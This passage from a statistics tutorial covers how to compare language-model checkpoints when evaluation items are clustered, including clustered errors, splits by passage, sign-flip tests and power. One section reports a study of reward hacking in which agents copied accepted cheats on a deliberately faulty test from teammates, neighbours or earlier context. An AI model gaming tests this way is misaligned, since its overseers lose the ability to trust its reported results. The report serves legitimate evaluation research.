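These correlations are for one model's scores, so they overstate the clustering in a comparison of two checkpoints. If both checkpoints always fail the same GAIA question, all its paired differences are zero. But when only one checkpoint has learned the step a question requires, every repeat shows the same difference, and pooling the repeats would count that one fact 64 times.

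Judges also repeat mistakes. At the median correlation in the study by Zhang and Martinez, treating ten ratings as independent makes the standard error 2.7 times too small. They also used a standard statistical model that assumes independent ratings to estimate how often a judge wrongly accepts an answer. The model's 95% intervals missed the rate computed from human labels in each of 42 settings.

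When one judge scores every item, it can introduce an error that no intraclass correlation reveals. Suppose the judge scores heavily hedged answers as refusals, and checkpoint 2 hedges more. If this happens only on certain passages, it raises ρ like any other difference between passages. If it happens on all passages, the apparent refusal rate rises evenly in both halves of every split. The p-value is then valid for the judge's scores, which have changed, but the developer will report a rise in refusals that did not happen. Clustered standard errors and whole-passage splits do not help, because the error is in the measurement.

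### Agents that interact

So far, each checkpoint has answered each prompt separately. Agents that work in teams can also copy each other, which makes their results dependent even if their tasks are unrelated.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how cheating spreads between such agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, so correct code could not pass. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the test and to report any problem they could not solve as specified. In one experiment, agents in teams of 4 or 16 could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of those that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

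In another experiment, Vaid placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The amount of dependence can therefore differ between the two models being compared.

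Suppose cheating spreads to 60% of agents in half of all networks and never starts in the other half. The intraclass correlation is 0.43, so the design effect for a network of 256 agents is about 110. The network therefore provides little more information than two independent agents would. If the developer runs one network per checkpoint, two identical checkpoints could easily show cheating rates of 60% and zero.

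The swap test would also fail here if the developer swapped individual agents between networks, because it requires independent responses.

The number of agents can be misleading, as it is in Vaid's network experiment. The reported 9,167 agents are about 2,292 agents counted once in each of four rounds, and they belong to only 12 networks. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where neighbours also shared links with each other. Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect such a difference. The task also matters, since none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated.

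Dependence can also pass from one task to the next through an agent's context. After seeing an accepted cheat on a first problem, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new problem's record was empty. Only 32% did so when the first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect came from the shared conversation. If agents working on the test half can read what agents wrote while working on the selection half, the two halves are no longer separate, even if the developer divided the tasks carefully.

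## Splitting by group, and tests that need no split

If the developer keeps each passage whole and uses a clustered standard error, the false positive rate returns to about 5%. Both changes fit into the multi-split method. For the running example, the repaired procedure is:

1. Name the independent unit before looking at any results. One way to find it is to ask what the developer would draw afresh if they built the suite again. Here they would draw new passages.
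2. Randomly assign 30 passages to the selection half and 30 to the test half. All the prompts on a passage go with it, and so do all the responses to them.
3. Use only the selection half to choose K features.
4. Use only the test half to compute a p-value for each chosen feature, allowing for correlation within passages.
5. Correct for the K tests, repeat with new random divisions of the passages, and combine the p-values, all as in the original method.

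If the passages are independent, the test half is again independent of the search. The earlier proof then applies unchanged, as long as the p-values in step 4 are valid.

For step 4, the developer can use Miller's clustered standard error from the previous section. When all clusters are the same size, they can get nearly the same standard error by averaging the ten differences on each passage and running an ordinary t-test on the 30 averages, which is simpler. With G clusters, the t-test's standard error is √(G/(G − 1)) times Miller's, or 1.7% larger for 30 clusters.

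With 600 independent prompts and 20 selected features, the smallest change the multi-split method could reliably detect is 7.4 percentage points. With ten prompts per passage, an intraclass correlation of 0.2 and splitting by passage, this rises to about 13.6 points. Most of the increase comes from the design effect of 2.8, which would affect any valid test of these data. Going from ten to twenty prompts per passage would reduce the standard error by only about 7%, while doubling the number of passages would reduce it by 29%.

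### Error rates with few clusters

A clustered standard error is an estimate, and with few clusters it tends to be too small. If the 30 passage averages in the test half are normally distributed, Miller's formula with the usual cut-off of ±1.96 gives a false positive rate of 6.4% instead of 5%. The error is relatively larger at strict levels. Twice the median with 20 selected features requires single-split p-values of 0.00125, and the actual false positive rate at that cut-off is about 0.0036. The t-test corrects both rates by raising the cut-offs from 1.96 to 2.05 and from 3.23 to 3.58.

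Didenko and colleagues cite a customary minimum of about 50 clusters, and they cite error rates of 8% to 12% for nominal 5% tests with 11 to 20 clusters. The calculation above gives 7% to 9% for that range, but it assumes clusters of equal size, and unequal sizes usually raise the error rate.

For unequal clusters, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, compare three versions of the standard error. All three reduce to the simple t-test when the clusters are equal. Simulations favour the jackknife version, which leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how much the estimate moves:

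SE = √[ ((G − 1)/G) × Σ (estimate without cluster c − full estimate)² ]

It is sometimes too cautious. The G estimates are worth reporting in any case, because they show whether a single passage accounts for the result.

MacKinnon and colleagues also recommend the wild cluster bootstrap. This method sets the effect to zero, then thousands of times reverses the signs of all the residuals in randomly chosen clusters and recomputes the test statistic. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) used it on data from 22 tasks, and the p-value for the main result rose from 0.0002 to 0.0018. Both values are significant at the 0.05 level for a single test, but a Bonferroni correction for 50 features would raise them to 0.01 and 0.09, and only the first would remain significant.

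Even the t-test can give p-values that are too small when a behaviour is rare. Suppose that in the test half, checkpoint 2 refuses one more prompt than checkpoint 1 on each of ten passages, and the other 20 show no change. The t-test gives a p-value of 0.0007. But only the ten passages that changed carry information, and if each were equally likely to change in either direction, the chance of all ten changing in the same direction would be 0.002. A developer with many rare features should compute the p-values in step 4 by flipping signs, as described below for the whole sample.

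Small evaluations have similar problems even when their questions are independent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of datasets with between 3 and 100 questions. With 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. With clustered questions, neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors gave the right coverage, and the only method they tried that did was a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster.

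Bowyer and colleagues simulated severe clustering, with a median intraclass correlation of about 0.59 under the distributions they chose. Their main comparison also favours the Bayesian intervals, because the simulations drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the Bayesian model assumes, which guarantees the right coverage on average. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the normal ones. However, they simulated clustering and paired comparisons separately, and a developer comparing checkpoints has both.

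*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to choose methods for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo warns against bootstrap confidence intervals at that size, and the accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. A Bayesian method for paired pass/fail scores worked in small samples but got worse above about 125 items. For a developer who averages over passages, each passage counts as one item. Thirty passages per half is above the 15-item minimum, but splitting 20 passages into halves of ten would fall below it.

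Some analysts instead use a mixed model, a regression that also estimates the variation between clusters. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) fitted a mixed model to six language models' answers to 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions in 14 subjects. The regression gives each subject one effect shared by all six models, which cancels in the difference between any two. Its standard error for a difference was 1.30 points, almost the same as the 1.28 points from a paired test that ignores subjects. To account for passages that affect the checkpoints differently, a developer would have to add an effect for each combination of passage and checkpoint. Mandujano Reyes also warns that when the clustering is weak, the software can estimate the variation between clusters as exactly zero.

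Treating each cluster as one observation is harder to get wrong. *DiagnosticIQ* does this in an appendix for its benchmark of maintenance questions generated from expert-written rules. For a single model's scores, the correlation between questions from the same rule averaged 0.896, which gives a design effect of about 40. A paired test with one observation per rule found no significant difference between the leading models. Its p-value was about three times that of the test that treated questions as independent, a modest change for such a large design effect. Pairing probably removed most of the correlation, because a rule that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others.

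### Unknown and overlapping groups

If prompts have no group labels, one option is to convert each prompt into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and group prompts whose vectors are close. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) found signs of such groups in all 15 benchmarks and subsets they examined. On four sets of adversarial prompts, treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

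Those factors assume the extreme case, in which each group counts as a single sample, and they describe the scores of two small models rather than paired differences. The groups are also approximate. On one of the four sets, groups based on human labels predicted results slightly worse than groups based on embeddings. Llewellyn and colleagues take this as a sign that fixed boundaries may not suit every benchmark.

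The developer should form the groups from the prompts alone. Llewellyn and colleagues let the models' success rates influence the number of groups. That is reasonable for estimating accuracy, but here it would let results from the test half affect how the developer splits the data.

Similar wording is only a rough guide to similar behaviour, and the correlation also depends on how the developer defines a feature. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) examines one model's scores on 11,873 reading questions about 1,204 paragraphs. The intraclass correlation within paragraphs was close to zero for the scores themselves, but 0.064 for an indicator of whether a score was in the top 10%, which implies a design effect of roughly 1.6. A developer who finds no clustering in response length could therefore still find it in "unusually long response". The paragraphs came from only 35 articles, so the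 article may be the better unit.

Sometimes each item belongs to two groups at once. Suppose a developer writes 600 safety prompts by combining 20 templates with 30 topics. Splitting by template leaves every topic in both halves, and splitting by topic leaves every template in both. To separate the halves completely, the developer has to split both:

1. Randomly choose 10 templates and 15 topics for selection. Their combinations give 150 prompts.
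2. Use the other 10 templates and 15 topics for testing, which gives another 150 prompts.
3. Discard the remaining 300 prompts for this split, because each shares a template or a topic with both halves.

Observations in the test half are still correlated within templates and within topics. The usual variance formula adds the variance clustered by template to the variance clustered by topic, then subtracts the ordinary variance, which the sum would otherwise count twice. With 10 templates, this formula will be unreliable for the reasons given above. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) develops permutation tests for this kind of data that do not rely on large samples. For one version, the proven limit on the false positive rate is twice the nominal level when there are equal numbers of both kinds of group, so guaranteeing a 5% limit requires testing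 at 2.5%. In simulations, the unadjusted level worked well.

If the right grouping is uncertain, the developer can repeat the analysis with increasingly coarse groups. Suppose the 60 passages come from 12 books. The developer splits first by prompt, then by passage, then by book, and reports all the results. A finding that holds when splitting by prompt but disappears when splitting by passage probably came from a few passages. A finding that disappears only when splitting by book is harder to interpret, because each half has just six books. The t-test would then need a t-statistic of about 6.5 to reach a p-value of 0.00125, so it could miss even a large real change.

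The standard errors at each level are more informative than the p-values. MacKinnon and colleagues describe two rules of thumb for choosing a level. One is to use the coarsest feasible groups, which is risky if there are few of them. The other is more cautious and uses the level with the largest standard error. Groups that are too fine lead to serious over-rejection, which they say gets worse as the clusters grow. Groups that are too coarse mainly reduce power, although with few groups they also cause some over-rejection. Choosing the level with a significance test for clustering is less safe, because the test will sometimes miss real correlation and the developer will then use groups that are too fine.

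### Testing every feature on all the items

With a list of features fixed in advance, the main alternative to splitting uses all 60 passages and reverses the signs of whole passages. For each feature, let D_c be the total of the paired differences on passage c, and compute

S = Σ D_c / √(Σ D_c²)

The procedure is then:

1. Compute S for all 1,000 features.
2. Toss a coin for each passage. If it lands heads, reverse the sign of every paired difference on that passage, for all features together.
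3. Recompute S for every feature and record the largest absolute value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 9,999.
5. A feature's adjusted p-value is (1 + C)/10,000, where C is the number of recorded maximums that are at least as large as the feature's own |S|.

Reversing a passage's differences is the same as swapping the two checkpoints' responses on it, so this is the earlier swap test with whole passages as units. Comparing each feature with the largest statistic over all features is known as the Westfall–Young method. It controls the FWER for the following reason:

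1. A false positive requires the largest |S| among the unchanged features to exceed about 95% of the recorded maximums.
2. Each recorded maximum covers all the features, so it is at least as large as the maximum over the unchanged ones in the same round.
3. The largest real |S| among the unchanged features must therefore also exceed about 95% of the flipped maximums for those features alone.
4. If reversing a passage's signs does not alter the joint distribution of the unchanged features, the real maximum and the flipped ones are exchangeable. The probability of step 3 is then at most 5%.

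Other versions of the method simulate data in which no feature has changed. They need a further assumption, subset pivotality, which means that the joint distribution of the statistics for unchanged features does not depend on whether other features changed. *Selection of a Model of Cerebral Activity for fMRI Group Data Analysis* (2010) gives a short proof under that assumption.

Sharing one coin toss across all features preserves the correlations between them. *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016) explains that this is why the method improves on Bonferroni's rule, which has to allow for any dependence. With 1,000 independent features, the cut-off barely falls, from 4.06 to 4.05. If the 1,000 features behave like 100 independent ones, it falls to 3.47. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011)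 shows that, under certain conditions, a permutation version does as well in the limit as a cut-off chosen with full knowledge of the dependence.

Adding closely related features therefore reduces the test's power only slightly. A developer who is unsure how many words make an answer "long" can include ten cutoffs as ten features. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) similarly uses sign flipping to test an effect under many versions of a regression, and proves that the test is valid as the number of clusters grows.

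The method also works well with few groups. Twelve books have 4,096 sign patterns, so the smallest possible adjusted p-value is 2/4,096, or 0.0005, however many features the developer tests. With six books in a test half, the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, so twice the median p-value could never be as low as 0.05.

The symmetry condition in step 4 holds under the identical-output null but can fail under the zero-average null. Suppose that on one passage in 60, checkpoint 1 refuses no prompts and checkpoint 2 refuses all of them, while on every other passage checkpoint 2 refuses slightly less often than checkpoint 1, so that the average change is zero. About 36% of suites with 60 passages will include none of the unusual passages. Those suites show only the small decrease, and with enough responses per prompt, both this test and a clustered t-test will wrongly reject the zero-average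 null.

The condition matters less in large samples. *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) proves that, with independent observations, the false positive rate approaches the nominal level even when the data are very skewed. Andreella and Finos (2026), in *Standardized Sign-Flipping Score Tests for Fixed Effects in Multivariate Clustered Data*, extend the result to clusters of different sizes and to several outcomes at once, provided that no cluster dominates the total. For a simple mean difference, their test reduces to the procedure above and gives the same result as a wild cluster bootstrap.

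In their simulations with one outcome, the test maintained its 5% level with as few as six clusters. With ten correlated outcomes and 100 clusters, its FWER was also close to 5%, while a mixed model with Holm's correction was much too conservative. Their proof keeps the number of outcomes fixed as the number of clusters grows, and they leave open what happens when both grow. So neither their proof nor their simulations cover 1,000 features on 60 passages.

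Randomly swapping the checkpoints' labels cannot check for this problem, because the swaps make the data symmetric. The developer could instead subtract each feature's average passage total from its 60 totals, then draw 60 passages with replacement and run the whole test on them, repeating the draw and test a few hundred times. The adjusted totals keep any skewness but average zero, so the share of runs with at least one finding roughly estimates the FWER.

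The permutation test in Chandrahas's *evalci* library flips the sign of each item separately, and the library handles clusters only in a bootstrap confidence interval. A developer who uses the permutation test should first reduce the data to one average per passage.

### Comparing power

For a fixed list of features, we can calculate how much power splitting loses if we assume that the 600 items are independent, the z-scores are normal, and the developer selects the feature of interest in every split along with 19 others. We write z for the feature's z-score on the whole sample.

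1. Each test half has half the items, so over many splits the median z-score is about z/√2.
2. Twice the median p-value, after correction for 20 tests, is at most 0.05 when the median z-score is at least 3.23.
3. The whole-sample z-score must therefore be at least 3.23 × √2 = 4.56.
4. Bonferroni's rule for 1,000 features on the whole sample needs only 4.06.

Dividing by √600 turns these cut-offs into effects of 0.186 and 0.166 standard deviations of the paired difference. A true effect exactly at the cut-off is detected half the time. Reaching 80% power requires true effects of 0.221 and 0.200 standard deviations, the 7.4 and 6.7 percentage points given earlier.

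The next table shows how many features Bonferroni's rule would have to cover before it needed the same whole-sample z-score as splitting.

| Features selected in each split | Whole-sample z-score that splitting needs | Features at which Bonferroni needs the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.17 | 33 |
| 5 | 3.97 | 700 |
| 20 | 4.56 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 4.92 | 59,000 |

A less conservative way of combining the splits would lower the numbers in the last column. But the table also assumes that the selection step never misses the feature, which makes splitting look better than it is. Suppose there are 10,000 features and the developer selects the 20 with the largest z-scores in each selection half. About 20 unchanged features lie beyond ±3.09 by chance, so the feature must pass roughly that cut-off in the selection half and 3.23 in the other half. Its z-scores in the two halves add up to a fixed total,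 so a higher score in one means a lower score in the other. To pass both cut-offs in at least half of the splits, the feature needs a whole-sample z-score of about 5.1, compared with 4.56 under Bonferroni's rule.

Splitting does worse than testing without a split, even with 10,000 features, when the selection step ranks features by the same differences that the developer will later test. It can do better if the selection uses other information. For example, a person who reads the responses may notice that a hundred small changes all reflect one habit, and define a single feature that measures it.

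### When to split and when to collect new items

To test a hypothesis that nobody could have listed in advance, the developer must either split the existing items or collect new ones. The table gives the smallest change each design detects with 80% power at an FWER of 5%, again with a variance of 1/9. The first row assumes that the developer selects the feature in every split.

| Design | Independent items | Ten items per passage, ρ = 0.2 |
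|---|---|---|
| 600 items, repeated splits, 20 features selected, twice the median | 7.4 points | 13.6 points |
| 600 items, no split, Bonferroni for 1,000 features | 6.7 | 12.0 |
| 600 items, no split, largest statistic, features equivalent to 100 independent ones | 5.9 | 10.4 |
| 600 items to form 20 hypotheses, 600 new items to test them | 5.3 | 9.2 |

The last design performs best because it uses twice as many items. With 1,200 independent items, repeated splitting would detect a change of about 5.2 points, and testing 1,000 fixed features on all the items would detect a change of 4.7. New items also support a clearer claim about each hypothesis, as explained earlier, and a language model has to write the hypotheses only once.

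The new items must come from new passages. Suppose the developer writes ten more prompts on each of the original 60 passages and uses them to test the feature that rose most in the original data, out of 1,000 features with no true change. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2 and independent features, the old and new averages for a feature have a correlation of 0.71. A one-sided 5% test would give a false positive about 82% of the time, even with a clustered standard error.

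New items are also useful when a developer compares one checkpoint after another. Dale, Rodu and colleagues (2026) show in *Data Reuse and the Long Shadow of Error* that reusing a dataset does not change the expected number of false positives but can make them occur together. For 20 tests at the 5% level with no real effects, the expected number is one, with a standard deviation of about 1 if the tests are independent and 4.4 if they are perfectly correlated. A developer who reuses one unlucky suite could therefore make the same mistake about every release.

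Splitting is worth using when new items are unavailable or very expensive. The items may be records of real incidents, or problems that specialists took months to write. A provider may also have withdrawn the older checkpoint, so nobody can collect its responses to new prompts. Even then, the suite needs enough independent groups for both halves. With 60 passages, the method will find large changes and miss most others. A developer with only a dozen groups would do better to choose a list of features in advance and run a sign-flip test on the whole sample.
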